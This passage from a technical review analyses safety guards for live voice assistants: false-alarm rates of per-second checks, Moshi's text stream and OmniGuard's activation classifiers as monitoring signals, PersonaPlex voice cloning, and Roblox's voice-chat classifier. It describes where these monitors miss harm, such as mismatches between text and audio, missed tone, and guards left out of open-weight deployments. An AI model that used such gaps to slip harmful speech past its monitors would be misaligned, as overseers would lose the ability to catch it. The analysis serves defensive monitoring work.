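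An F1 of 0.865 is too low for automatic action. If the errors were split evenly between fraudulent and legitimate calls, the system would flag about 14% of legitimate callers as fraudsters after 10 seconds.

The later scores may also overstate the model's ability, because the scripted calls contain shortcuts. A trivial classifier that used only call length reached a ROC-AUC of 0.86 when Vo and colleagues combined three training runs. On a Mandarin benchmark with 7,021 test calls, a version of StreamFraudNet was right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "fraud". A much larger audio model that reasons before it answers had reached 84%.

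Neither test shows how long the detector takes to react once a scam begins, because nobody had marked that moment in the recordings. Since each verdict averages over the whole call so far, a scam that starts after nine harmless minutes might raise the score only slowly. StreamFraudNet shows that a classifier can update its verdict during a call from sound alone, but it covers only fraud and has not been very reliable so far.

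### False alarms in a ten-minute call

A guard that checks a call every second has 600 chances in ten minutes to be wrong. If each check on harmless speech has a probability p of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 600, this is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ = 45%. A guard that is right about harmless speech 99.9% of the time would still disturb nearly half of harmless calls.

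| False alarms per check | 1-minute call | 10-minute call | 1-hour call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 45% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |

As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, most alarms would be false if harmful calls are rare. With one harmful call in 1,000, about 450 harmless ten-minute calls would trigger a false alarm for every justified alarm.

If a guard checks a call every second, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 60,000 checks to keep false alarms to 1% of harmless ten-minute calls. To be 95% confident of such a rate, its developer would need to run about 180,000 independent harmless checks, or 50 hours of audio, without a false alarm. VoiceSHIELD's test produced one false alarm on 647 safe clips, which is compatible with any true rate from almost zero to 0.9%. At the measured rate of 0.15%, a check every second would cause a false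 alarm in about 60% of harmless ten-minute calls.

Measured false-alarm rates for text guards vary greatly with the conversation. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper on another streaming guard, reports that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% of harmless replies in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 1.94% in WildChat, a collection of real chats. These rates are per reply and include all the token checks within it. If errors in different replies were independent, 2% of 20-reply calls would have at least one false alarm at the Alpaca rate, and 32% would at the WildChat rate. A guard that does very well on simple test data can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be usable in a real product.

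### Reducing false alarms, and what it costs

The 45% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are in live audio. Neighbouring checks share most of their context, including the voice, background noise and topic. The table shows how this changes the result when the overall rate stays at 0.1% per check. "Runs of ten" means that a false alarm, once it starts, lasts for ten checks on average.

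| Arrangement | Harmless ten-minute calls with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Single flag, independent errors | 45% |
| Single flag, errors in runs of ten | 6% |
| Two flags in a row, independent errors | 0.06% |
| Two flags in a row, errors in runs of ten | 5% |
| Threshold raised to 1 false alarm in 60,000 checks | 1% |
| Confirming check that clears 74% of false alarms | 14% |

When errors are correlated, most callers get no false alarms, but the others get about ten in a row. The errors can also fall mainly on particular people. If callers with a certain accent made up 1% of all callers, and a guard gave a false alarm in 10% of checks on them and in none on anyone else, its average rate would still be 0.1%. Only 1% of calls would have a false alarm, including nearly every ten-minute call from people with that accent. Developers should therefore report false alarms per call and per group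 of speakers as well as per check.

Requiring two flags in a row removes most false flags if errors are independent, but very few if they persist from one check to the next. In *PGuard*'s tests, over 95% of the replies that its steadier version flagged kept a high risk score for at least 20 tokens in a row. The test set contained risky content, so many of those flags were correct, but false flags may persist in the same way. The rule also delays action by one check, which lets the listener hear another 15 characters at one check a second, and it misses harm that shows up in only a single check.

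A higher threshold reduces false alarms whether or not they are correlated, but the guard then misses more harm. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful checks are normally distributed with averages of 0 and 4, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. This would be a very good classifier, with a ROC-AUC of 0.998. A threshold of 3.09 gives the false-alarm rate of 0.1% and misses 18% of harmful checks. To lower the false-alarm rate to 1 in 60,000, the developer has to raise the threshold to 4.15, and the guard then misses 56%. If the harmful passage lasts several checks, the guard has more chances to catch it, but each one takes another second.

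Having a second, slower model review only the flagged cases is often the better option. In *PGuard*'s test on Alpaca, the streaming guard flagged 0.215% of replies, and an external model's review reduced that to 0.056%. The 14% in the table assumes that the second model would clear the same proportion of flags in a live call and that the two models' errors are independent. The second model can't catch anything the first guard missed, and if it wrongly clears 5% of the justified alarms, those cases are missed too.

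The second check also takes time, but only after a flag. The app could pause the assistant's speech when the fast guard flags it, and continue if the slower one finds nothing wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, a harmless ten-minute call would have 0.6 such pauses on average. If the review took as long as AudioGuard's, each pause would last 1.4 seconds, which most callers would probably take for a slow connection. With interruptions this minor, developers could lower the fast guard's threshold to catch more harm, as long as a single flag never ends a call. Vo and colleagues are similarly cautious about their scam detector. They say its predictions should support a review by people or fixed rules, because automatic blocking would cut off legitimate calls.

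## Moshi and OmniGuard: reading signals inside the model

AudioGuard, VoiceSHIELD and StreamGuard work outside the assistant, on its sound or text. A developer who has the assistant's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can also use what the model computes while producing an answer. Moshi, an open full-duplex model, produces a text version of its speech as it speaks. OmniGuard trains a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a request.

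### Seventeen tokens every 80 milliseconds

The research lab Kyutai released Moshi in September 2024. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it the first open-source dialogue system that takes in and produces speech in real time. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, describe a loop that runs 12.5 times per second:

1. The codec Mimi turns the latest 80 milliseconds of the user's audio into eight tokens.
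2. A large network, which started as a text model with 7 billion parameters, processes everything so far (the user's audio, Moshi's own audio and Moshi's own text) and predicts Moshi's next text token.
3. A smaller network then predicts eight audio tokens for Moshi.
4. The model also predicts the user's next eight tokens. In a live call the software ignores this prediction and uses the real audio.

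Moshi uses 17 tokens per step. It has no turn detector. It normally generates near-silence while the user talks, but it can also talk over them.

Moshi produces its seven acoustic tokens one step after the token that carries the meaning, because this delay improved the speech. Moshi therefore needs at least two steps, or 160 milliseconds, to respond, and in practice it takes about 200 milliseconds. According to Kyutai (2024), it can run in real time on a MacBook Pro.

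### What the inner monologue reveals

Kyutai calls the text stream an "inner monologue", but it contains only the words Moshi says aloud, not private reasoning. A monitor can use the stream to check what Moshi is saying, but the stream doesn't show why Moshi is saying it.

Kyutai added the text to make Moshi speak better. In one spoken test, Moshi answered 62.3% of the questions correctly with the text, compared with 21.0% for an audio-only version. The text adds one token per step. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep it even if they don't care about monitoring.

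Moshi also produces text slightly before sound. It generates a word's first text token in the step where the word begins, but the acoustic tokens for that step come one step later, so a guard has about 80 milliseconds before the word becomes audible. StreamGuard takes less than 10 milliseconds per decision, so it could stop a word it flags before the user hears it. At 15 characters per second, a check that took half a second would let about six characters through.

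But the guard can't get further ahead than that. If Moshi says, "Take all of the tablets," and the guard detects the danger only at "tablets," the user has already heard "Take all of the." Moshi can also take several steps to write out a long word, so the user may hear its beginning before the guard has the whole word.

A developer could train the model to write its text further ahead of the audio. Kyutai did this for a speech synthesiser built on the same design, where the text runs two seconds ahead. In a conversation, the guard would gain two seconds, but Moshi would probably also start each reply two seconds later.

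The stream also contains padding tokens for steps when no new text is due. A special token ends the padding just before a word, and forcing Moshi to produce this token makes it start talking immediately. A guard could presumably silence the model by forcing padding, but Défossez and colleagues don't report testing this. Muting the playback is more certain to work.

A monitor with access to the model's probabilities can also detect when the output is breaking down. Défossez and colleagues compressed Moshi and found that severe compression produced gibberish, noise and repetition. Some of these faults could be detected from the entropy of the tokens, a measure of how varied they are. Their method measures entropy over 128 steps at a time, about ten seconds of speech, so it would suit a fault alarm better than a content filter.

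### How closely the text must match the sound

Moshi has learned to make its audio and text agree, but nothing in the model forces the audio to follow the text. The less closely they match, the less useful the text is to a monitor. A single mismatched word can be enough for the monitor to let a dangerous sentence through.

The nearest published figure is for Kyutai's speech synthesiser. When a recogniser transcribed its output, 4.7% of the words differed from the text the synthesiser was given. This includes the recogniser's own mistakes, so the true mismatch was probably lower. But the synthesiser had the text two seconds in advance, and the test used short passages of read English. Moshi has no such lead in conversation and may do worse.

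A developer can measure the mismatch by running a speech recogniser on Moshi's audio and comparing the transcript with the inner monologue. The same comparison could run asynchronously during calls and raise an alarm if the two differ more than usual. Even when they match perfectly, the comparison doesn't check how Moshi says the words. Kyutai fine-tuned Moshi on synthetic speech modelled on an actor's recordings in more than 70 speaking styles, and the text is the same whether Moshi says a sentence kindly or as a threat.

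### Why the user gets no transcript

The inner monologue contains text of Moshi's speech but not the user's. Défossez and colleagues left out the user's text because transcribing the user live would be difficult, and because relying on an external recogniser would contradict their aim of going directly from speech to speech. At least one later design, BayLing-Duplex, has the same problem. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a test of full-duplex models, describes it as processing the user's speech, the system's text and the system's speech, with no text of the user's speech.

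An operator who wants a transcript of the user has to add a speech recogniser. Kyutai showed that a version of Moshi can transcribe speech if its text runs two seconds behind the audio. It got 5.7% of words wrong on read speech, compared with 3.6% for a specialised recogniser with a similar delay. During the two-second delay, Moshi can say about 30 characters of an answer. As with OpenAI's Realtime API, the transcript would come from a separate process and might differ from what the model understood.

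### Kyutai's safety tests

Kyutai published four safety tests with Moshi in 2024.

The first covered toxic content. Kyutai trained Moshi on synthetic conversations in which it refuses unethical or sexual requests, then scored it on ALERT, a collection of prompts about subjects such as hate, weapons and self-harm. Moshi scored 83.05, eighth among 11 models. GPT-4 scored 99.18 and the open model Mistral 75.45. Défossez and colleagues conclude that Moshi is safe enough because it is "not generating toxic content," which is hard to reconcile with its score. They also graded only the text, so the score doesn't cover tone.

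The second test measured whether Moshi kept its own voice. Kyutai generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic speaker and compared the voices. Moshi sounded more like the other speaker than like itself in 133 of 10,382 segments (1.3%), or about once every 45 minutes. Some of these may be errors by the software that compared the voices. Kyutai relied on training alone to keep the voice consistent, while OpenAI also used a classifier that ends the call when the model uses the wrong voice.

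The third test checked whether the model copied its training data. An early version, trained before Kyutai removed duplicates from the data, could reproduce the most common 16-second clip. Given the first three seconds, it continued with an exact copy almost every time. After removing the duplicates, Kyutai found no copies of the clip in 100,000 attempts. Training the model for conversation also stopped the copying, but Défossez and colleagues warn that someone could undo this by training it further.

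In its last test, Kyutai tried watermarking audio, without success. An existing watermark scored 0.9999 on unchanged ten-second clips. The score fell to 0.08, about the same as for audio without a watermark, after Moshi's own codec, Mimi, compressed and restored the clips. Kyutai then tried to hide a watermark in the choice of audio tokens. A detector has to recover those tokens from the sound to find the watermark, but Mimi recovered the first token in each frame only 77% of the time and the others less often. These results are from 2024 and don't cover newer watermarks, such as the one OpenAI now adds to GPT-Live.

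### What PersonaPlex changed

Moshi has one voice and one role. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Nvidia that lets the operator choose both. The researchers started with Moshi's weights and trained them further on about 2,250 hours of synthetic conversations, most of them customer service calls. The training took six hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

The operator sets up PersonaPlex through the same streams that Moshi uses for speaking, putting a description of the role in the text stream and a short voice sample in the assistant's audio stream. The model then continues in that role and voice. PersonaPlex scored 0.57 for similarity to the voice sample, where 1 is a perfect match, and Moshi scored 0.10. The version that Nvidia released scores 0.65.

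This removes the protection that Moshi got from having only one voice. A classifier like OpenAI's could compare the output with the chosen voice, but if the operator has supplied a recording of somebody else, a match would only show that the imitation worked. The operator would need to check the sample, for example by getting proof that the speaker agreed to its use. Nvidia used synthetic voices in the synthetic conversations that trained the released version, which protects the privacy of people whose recordings it might otherwise have used but doesn't protect people whose voices users may copy.

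PersonaPlex still writes the inner monologue, so a text guard can work as it does with Moshi. But the text stream also contains the role description, which may include confidential data. In one of Nvidia's test scenarios, a health insurance agent has a customer's Social Security number in its instructions, and a caller asks whether a slightly different number is the one on file. The test checks whether the agent gets such details right, handles rude callers and deals with requests it can't fulfil, but none of its seven question types checks whether the caller has a right to the information.

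Roy and colleagues report no tests of toxic content, misuse of voices or watermarks, and they leave "post-training alignment" for future work. In its model card, NVIDIA asks developers to ensure the model meets their industry's requirements and to address misuse. A company that uses PersonaPlex on its phone line therefore has to supply most safeguards itself.

### How OmniGuard finds a useful layer

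The inner monologue doesn't help with the user's side of the call, but a model's activations can, because they contain information about what a spoken request means. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to detect harmful requests without a transcript.

A model has dozens of layers, so the developer first has to choose one. Verma and colleagues look for a layer where a spoken sentence and its transcript produce similar activations. They compute a U-Score for each layer:

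U-Score = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of non-matching pairs

A matching pair is a recording and its own transcript, and a non-matching pair is a recording and the transcript of a different one. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The second term is necessary because some layers make everything look alike. The numbers in this example are invented:

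| Layer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | U-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Matching pairs are more similar in the early layer than in the middle one, but random pairs in the early layer are almost as similar. The middle layer represents what the sentences mean, whether they arrive as sound or text. Verma and colleagues tested the speech model LLaMA-Omni on 636 recordings and transcripts, and layer 21 of 32 scored highest. To compare languages, they tested the text model Llama 3.3 on translated sentences, and layer 57 of 81 scored highest.

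They then train the classifier:

1. They take 2,800 written requests, half of them harmful, and convert the English versions to speech with the synthesiser Kokoro.
2. They run each recording through LLaMA-Omni and average the activations at layer 21 over all tokens.
3. They train a small network with two hidden layers to predict from this average whether the request is harmful. LLaMA-Omni itself doesn't change.

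If a layer represents a request similarly in English and Hindi, a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests in one language should recognise them in the other. The results for text support this. Verma and colleagues trained a classifier on about half of 73 languages, including 20 artificial codes, and it was right 81.9% of the time on the rest. Accuracy also depended on the layer, averaging 73.4% across four test sets with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer.

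Verma and colleagues trained the audio classifier on speech, so the audio results don't test the same claim. To test whether a classifier trained on text also works on sound, they would have had to use only text for training.

For live voice, the main advantage of using activations is that the classifier works on the model's own representation of the request, so OmniGuard has no separate speech recogniser that could transcribe it wrongly. If the activations don't capture what a request means, the classifier may miss it, but the model is then also less likely to give a useful answer.

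OmniGuard probably judges the voice less well because of how it chooses its layer. It picks one with a high U-Score, which means that the layer represents a recording much like its transcript. If the two representations were identical, OmniGuard would miss the same things as a transcript filter. In practice they differ, so some information about the voice may remain, but Verma and colleagues didn't test whether the classifier can use it.

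### How good the audio results are

OmniGuard's average accuracy on nine sets of spoken requests was 93.1%. For six of them, Verma and colleagues also tested two text guards on the written requests:

| Test set | OmniGuard, speech | OmniGuard, English text | Llama Guard 3, English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
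| SaladBench | 94.2% | 90.2% | 67.0% |
| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| Toxicity Jigsaw | 82.0% | 93.2% | 72.2% |

The first five sets contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. On Toxicity Jigsaw, which also contains harmless text, OmniGuard did 11 points worse on speech than on text. If its errors were split evenly, it would flag about 18% of harmless requests, far too many for a phone line. Verma and colleagues don't publish the false-alarm rate.

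Kokoro also produced both the training recordings and the spoken versions of these six sets, so the classifier may have adapted to that one synthesiser. OmniGuard scored between 91.1% and 94.4% on the other three sets, which came from elsewhere. These scores are reassuring about how it handles unfamiliar recordings, but not about how often it raises false alarms.

OmniGuard is fast, though Verma and colleagues measured its speed on text. It took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the next-fastest guard and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. These times probably cover all 520 requests in AdvBench, since Cloudflare gives about half a second for a single request to Llama Guard 3. OmniGuard is so fast because the assistant has already done most of the computation, which OmniGuard's time doesn't include.

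The published version also needs the whole request, because it averages over all tokens. In a full-duplex call, a request has no clear end, and averaging over the whole call would dilute a short harmful passage, as it does in VoiceSHIELD. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) offers a better method for streaming. It applies a classifier to the activations at every token and smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. A developer could try this on Moshi's 80-millisecond steps.

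### What researchers have found since

No one seems to have independently replicated OmniGuard's audio results. An unrelated system with the same name, *OmniGuard* (December 2025), consists of separate guard models that reason about text, images, video and audio before giving a verdict, so it lacks the speed advantage of reusing activations.

Work on text models supports the basic idea. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that classifiers using Llama 3.1's activations achieved F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three test sets while adding less than 0.2% to the model's size. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) found that activations reveal harmful intent before the model writes its first word, though how clearly varies between model families and layers.

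The best layer also depends on the task. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), a study of four models, information about self-harm was clearest 93–97% of the way through the network. OmniGuard's layers are about two-thirds of the way through, and its last layer did worst. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Verma and colleagues wanted a layer that different languages share. But a developer who wants to detect self-harm in a voice call can't assume that layer 21 is the best choice.

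It is harder to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation classifiers on 70 harmful requests and 70 legitimate ones about similar material, such as deploying malware versus analysing it after an attack. A harmful request could score higher than its harmless counterpart, but the two groups' scores overlapped, so no single threshold could catch most of the harmful requests without blocking many legitimate ones. This suggests using activations to choose which requests get a slower check, as with the two-stage guards for text.

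The claim about languages also has limits. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in other languages. Their performance got worse in languages with less training data when the harmless examples resembled harmful ones. OmniGuard's figure of 81.9% comes largely from sets of harmful requests, so it would not reveal this weakness.

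### Which signal needs what access

The two signals complement each other, since one covers what the assistant says and the other what the user asks.

| | Inner monologue | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Moshi's own words | The user's request |
| Earliest use | About 80 ms before each word | After the request, as published |
| Misses | Tone, and everything the user says | Probably most of the voice, and fine distinctions |
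| Access needed | The model's text output | The model's internal activations |
| After retraining | Usually still there, but needs a new accuracy test | Needs a new test and probably new training |

A company can give its customers the text without revealing how its model works, as OpenAI does with transcripts. Activations are normally available only to people who run the model. Verma and colleagues therefore say that OmniGuard doesn't work with closed models, but the company that owns a closed model can still use it. Customers would have to rely on the company's own claims about how well OmniGuard works.

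Retraining can remove some of these signals. PersonaPlex, Nvidia's retrained version of Moshi, still has the text stream because Nvidia kept Moshi's architecture, but it no longer has a single fixed voice. Roy and colleagues don't report how well the text still matches the speech. Other groups have also retrained Moshi, and *M3-DuplexBench* lists two Japanese versions and one improved with reinforcement learning.

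An activation classifier is more fragile because it depends on one model's exact activations. Retraining the model can change the activations for the same request, and the old classifier will still return a score even if the score has become meaningless. The developer should therefore choose the layer again, retrain the classifier and set a new threshold, which takes little compute with 2,800 examples. The process also has to include harmless requests from real calls, or the developer won't notice a rise in false alarms.

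Retraining can also weaken the model's refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* uses an activation classifier to prevent this. The classifier estimates how risky each training example is, and training then keeps the new model closer to the original on the risky ones. This could help a company that adapts PersonaPlex to its own calls, although the method comes from work on text.

### When anyone can run the weights

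Both checks work only if the operator chooses to use them. Moshi generates its inner monologue whether or not the text is checked by a guard, and OmniGuard is separate software that an operator can leave out. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* names voice phishing as a possible misuse of fluent full-duplex agents, and a fraudster who downloads such a model has no reason to install a guard that would stop the scam.

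Nvidia allows commercial use of PersonaPlex, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia open sources PersonaPlex a voice AI that listens and talks*. The licence terms are a legal barrier that can discourage a company with a reputation to lose, but they don't technically stop anyone. Kyutai could record everything its own online demo generates and later check whether a suspicious recording came from there, but it has no such record for copies that run on other people's computers.

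Protection against deliberate misuse therefore has to come before release or from the receiving end. Before release, the developer can remove material from the training data, as Kyutai did with duplicate clips. After release, a phone company or the person who answers can use a scam detector that doesn't depend on the caller's cooperation, though StreamFraudNet's results show that these detectors are still unreliable.

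Open weights do have a safety advantage for operators who want to protect their users. Any researcher can run Moshi, attach a guard to its text stream and count how many words of a harmful sentence get through before the guard reacts. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure this for GPT-Live's checks. NVIDIA uses "open, inspectable weights" as a selling point for Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, its newer full-duplex model, which it offers to selected developers.

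A watermark could in principle survive an open release if it were part of the weights. Défossez and colleagues note that users can easily switch off a watermark that separate code adds to the output. They point to a newer approach that marks the training data, so that the model learns to reproduce the watermark. It is an open question whether such a watermark would survive further training, and Nvidia needed only six hours of such training to give Moshi any voice the operator wants.

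## Roblox's classifier for live voice chat

Researchers tested AudioGuard, VoiceSHIELD and OmniGuard on recordings, so their results don't show whether a classifier can keep up with a huge number of live conversations. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, has used one on speech between players since at least 2024. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes how its engineers built the system, and the company has released three versions of the classifier for others to use. Version 3 came out in June 2026 and was still the latest that August, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

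### From the microphone to a warning

Roblox's engineering posts describe the following steps:

1. A voice activity detector removes audio without speech, which reduced the classifier's workload by about 10%.
2. The classifier receives the speech in clips of up to 15 seconds. Roblox chose this length because 75% of utterances in its voice chat were shorter.
3. An audio encoder processes the clip, and the classifier gives each kind of violation its own score, since one remark can break several rules.
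4. A second model chooses the consequence.
5. The player sees a warning on the screen and can appeal. Players who keep breaking the rules can lose access to voice chat.

The 2024 design Roblox chose had 48 million parameters and took 50 milliseconds to process each second of audio, or 0.75 seconds for a full clip. If every request at the peak load of 2,000 per second had been a full clip, Roblox would have needed about 1,500 copies of the model running at once (2,000 × 0.75). Most clips are shorter, so the real number was probably lower. Peak load has since risen to 10,000 requests per second, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026).

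Most of the delay comes from waiting for the clip to finish. In a general account of its moderation, Roblox (2025) says the classifier acts within 15 seconds. The company can block a text message within milliseconds, before anyone reads it, but says it can't block voice in the same way. By the time the warning appears, the other players have usually heard the remark.

Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that speech recognition turns voice chat into text, which an in-house model then classifies. The 2024 engineering post rules this out for the live system because transcribing all voice chat would be too slow and expensive, and says Roblox used transcription only to prepare training data. Roblox may have confused the two processes in the EU report, or it may now use both. The released model takes audio, but outsiders can't confirm that the live system doesn't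 use transcripts.

### Labels from a text filter

Roblox began the project with almost no labelled speech, and labelling thousands of hours by hand in every language would have taken years, so its engineers automated the work. Software split recordings at the silences, an open-source speech recogniser transcribed the pieces, and an adapted version of Roblox's text-chat filter labelled the transcripts. The engineers then trained the audio model to predict those labels from the sound.

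This method produces both random and systematic errors. If the recogniser misses a slur in one clip out of ten, the model can still learn what the slur sounds like from the other nine, so random mistakes matter less as the data grows. But the filter gives "nice shot, genius" the same label whether the player sounds impressed or cruel, so the model can't learn the difference from these labels, however many hours it trains on. If players swear more when they shout, the model could also learn to flag harmless shouting.

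For version 1, Roblox used human labels only to test the model. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that labels based on transcripts can't fully capture the nuances of voice chat, so Roblox added a second round of training on human labels for version 2. Version 3 used 29,000 hours of audio labelled by people and 250,000 hours labelled by machine.

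### Did the model learn more than the words?

The most detailed public test comes from Roblox researchers, in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana et al., 2024). They trained a classifier on 4,080 hours of machine-labelled English speech and tested it on 493 hours labelled by people. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. For each category, random guessing would score roughly that category's share of the test data.

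| Category | Share of test audio | Audio model | Audio model trained with text guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Racism | 11% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Bullying | 15% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Dating and sexting | 12% | 35.4% | 37.9% |

For the last column, Liu and colleagues trained the model to represent each clip more like a text model represents its transcript. The finished classifier still used only audio. Scores rose in every category even though people had labelled the test clips, which suggests that moderators object mostly to the words.

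The model was much weaker on bullying and sexting than on profanity. Liu and colleagues say this is because these categories depend more on meaning than on keywords. Tone may also contribute, and so may earlier conversation that a 15-second clip leaves out. The published scores can't separate these causes, because they include no separate result for clips of harmless words spoken in a hostile tone.

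Human-labelled tests could therefore reveal a blind spot inherited from the text filter, but Roblox hasn't published the necessary comparison. It says its audio model is as accurate as the labelling pipeline but doesn't give the pipeline's score on the same clips. If the text filter chose the clips for human labelling, people would rarely get to correct what it misses. Abuse reports are a better source of clips because players report what they hear, and Roblox says it uses such reports to improve its training data in general.

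Version 3 has a category for disruptive audio, which presumably depends less on words than the other categories do. But Roblox left this category out of the evaluation in the version 3 model card, the technical description that comes with the download. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover the category that would best show the value of using sound.

Outside research supports skipping the transcript. *MuTox* (2024) reports that its audio classifier beat systems that transcribe speech and then classify the text on every task tested. Those systems covered a similar number of languages, so a specialised English system might have done better.

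### How accurate is it on recordings?

The released versions compare as follows. Recall and precision are for English, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 94.6 million | 120.2 million | about 300 million |
| Languages | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Violation categories | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine-labelled training audio | 2,374 hours | over 100,000 hours | 250,000 hours |
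| Recall | 30.9% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| Precision | – | 63.9% | 68.5% |

The version 2 figures come from Roblox's model card; the announcement gives a recall of 59.1%. Recall nearly doubled from version 1, but Roblox changed the architecture and added both human labels and far more data, so nobody can tell how much the labels contributed.

Version 1 also shows that an easy test can overstate a model's performance. Roblox reported an average precision of 94.48% on 9,795 clips, 57% of which were violations. In the later test, the same model missed more than two-thirds of violations at the 1% threshold.

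The share of violations in a test set follows from the published figures. If R is recall, P is precision and π is the share of violations, then

π / (1 − π) = 0.01 × P / (R × (1 − P))

For English in version 3, this gives 3.1%. Out of 10,000 clips, about 310 would be violations. The classifier would catch 210 of them, miss 100 and wrongly flag 97 harmless clips. The same calculation makes it possible to compare languages on equal terms:

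| Language | Recall | Published precision | Violations in test set (calculated) | Precision if 3.1% were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% | 71% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3% | 69% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% | 55% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11% | 49% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6% | 49% |

The classifier's published precision is higher for Russian and Arabic than for English, but only because their test sets contained a larger share of violations. If that share were the same as in English, about half of the Arabic flags would be wrong, and the classifier would still miss 70% of violations. Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. So the classifier may not be good enough to rely on in every language listed as supported.

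Upgrading isn't always an improvement either. Roblox says recall rose by a relative 14% across the eight languages that version 2 supported, weighted by how much players use each one. Yet the two model cards show an increase only in English. In German, recall fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. Changes in the test sets may explain the drop, since the calculated share of violations in Portuguese fell from 9% to 3% between the two cards. A developer with mostly German or Japanese callers should test both versions on their own recordings.

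Roblox (2025) said its model processed up to 400,000 hours of active speech a day, which is equivalent to 96 million 15-second clips. At that volume, wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless clips would produce more than 900,000 false flags a day. The real number may be much lower, because Roblox said in 2024 that it used conservative thresholds for warnings. But a stricter threshold also misses more violations, and Roblox doesn't publish the live threshold or the recall at that threshold.

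Players can find the warnings hard to understand. *Voice chat moderation AI frequently hallucinates, resulting in a false ban* (2026), a forum complaint, says that a normal conversation mentioning "potato chips" led to warnings and a ban without a stated reason. A reply says the team couldn't reproduce the problem. One complaint can't establish the error rate, but it does illustrate a drawback of classifying sound directly, which is that a harassment score doesn't identify the offending words. In 2024 Roblox was exploring keyword detection, partly to give players more context for a penalty.

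### Do warnings change how people talk?

After the first rollout, Roblox reported 15.3% fewer severe voice abuse reports and 11.4% fewer violations per minute of speech. It attributes the improvement to the warnings and mentions experiments, but doesn't describe a control group, the number of players or the length of the test. It also doesn't say how it counted violations. If it counted them with the classifier, some of the decline in violations could come from players learning to avoid what the classifier detects.

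Roblox also says that abuse reports in the United States fell by more than 50% per hour of speech after it launched the classifier and the warnings. It is unclear how much of the drop these caused, because Roblox shipped more than 40 safety improvements in 2024 alone. Later comparisons will also have to account for the facial age checks that Roblox introduced worldwide in January 2026. Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom that players must now pass an age check to chat, and that only those aged 13 or over can use voice.

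The effect of suspensions is better documented. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two field experiments on Roblox. The first, with 511,304 users, compared one-hour and one-day suspensions after a first violation in the past month. The second, with 262,745 users, compared one-day and three-day suspensions after a second violation. The longer suspensions reduced repeat offences for at least three weeks. All three researchers list Roblox as an affiliation, but the experiments provide stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison would.

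The suspensions weren't specific to voice chat, and both groups in each experiment received one, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a warning compared with no action. The closest result for warnings comes from text chat, where Roblox found that notifications and time-outs together reduced filtered messages by 5%. It is plausible, as Roblox argues, that immediate consequences deter some players, but how much voice warnings help remains uncertain.

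### What an AI assistant could borrow

Roblox's system is good evidence that a company can classify sound directly in a very large number of conversations. The 2024 system ran on ordinary processors without graphics cards. A voice assistant developer could train a classifier the same way, by labelling speech with an existing text filter and then correcting the model with human labels. This classifier could check the user's side of a full-duplex call without waiting for a transcript.

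The released model would be a poor fit for voice assistants. Its categories come from the rules of a games platform, so it might flag a user who swears about a broken laptop, but it has no named category for self-harm or dangerous medical advice. Roblox trained it on players' voice chat, and its accuracy on an assistant's clear synthetic voice is unknown.

A warning or suspension may still deter a user who keeps asking an assistant for help with harassment. But a warning doesn't retrain the assistant, and a correction can't undo the harm after a caller has swallowed four tablets because the assistant said to take four instead of one. At 15 characters per second, an assistant can say 225 characters during one of Roblox's 15-second clips, enough for several dangerous instructions.

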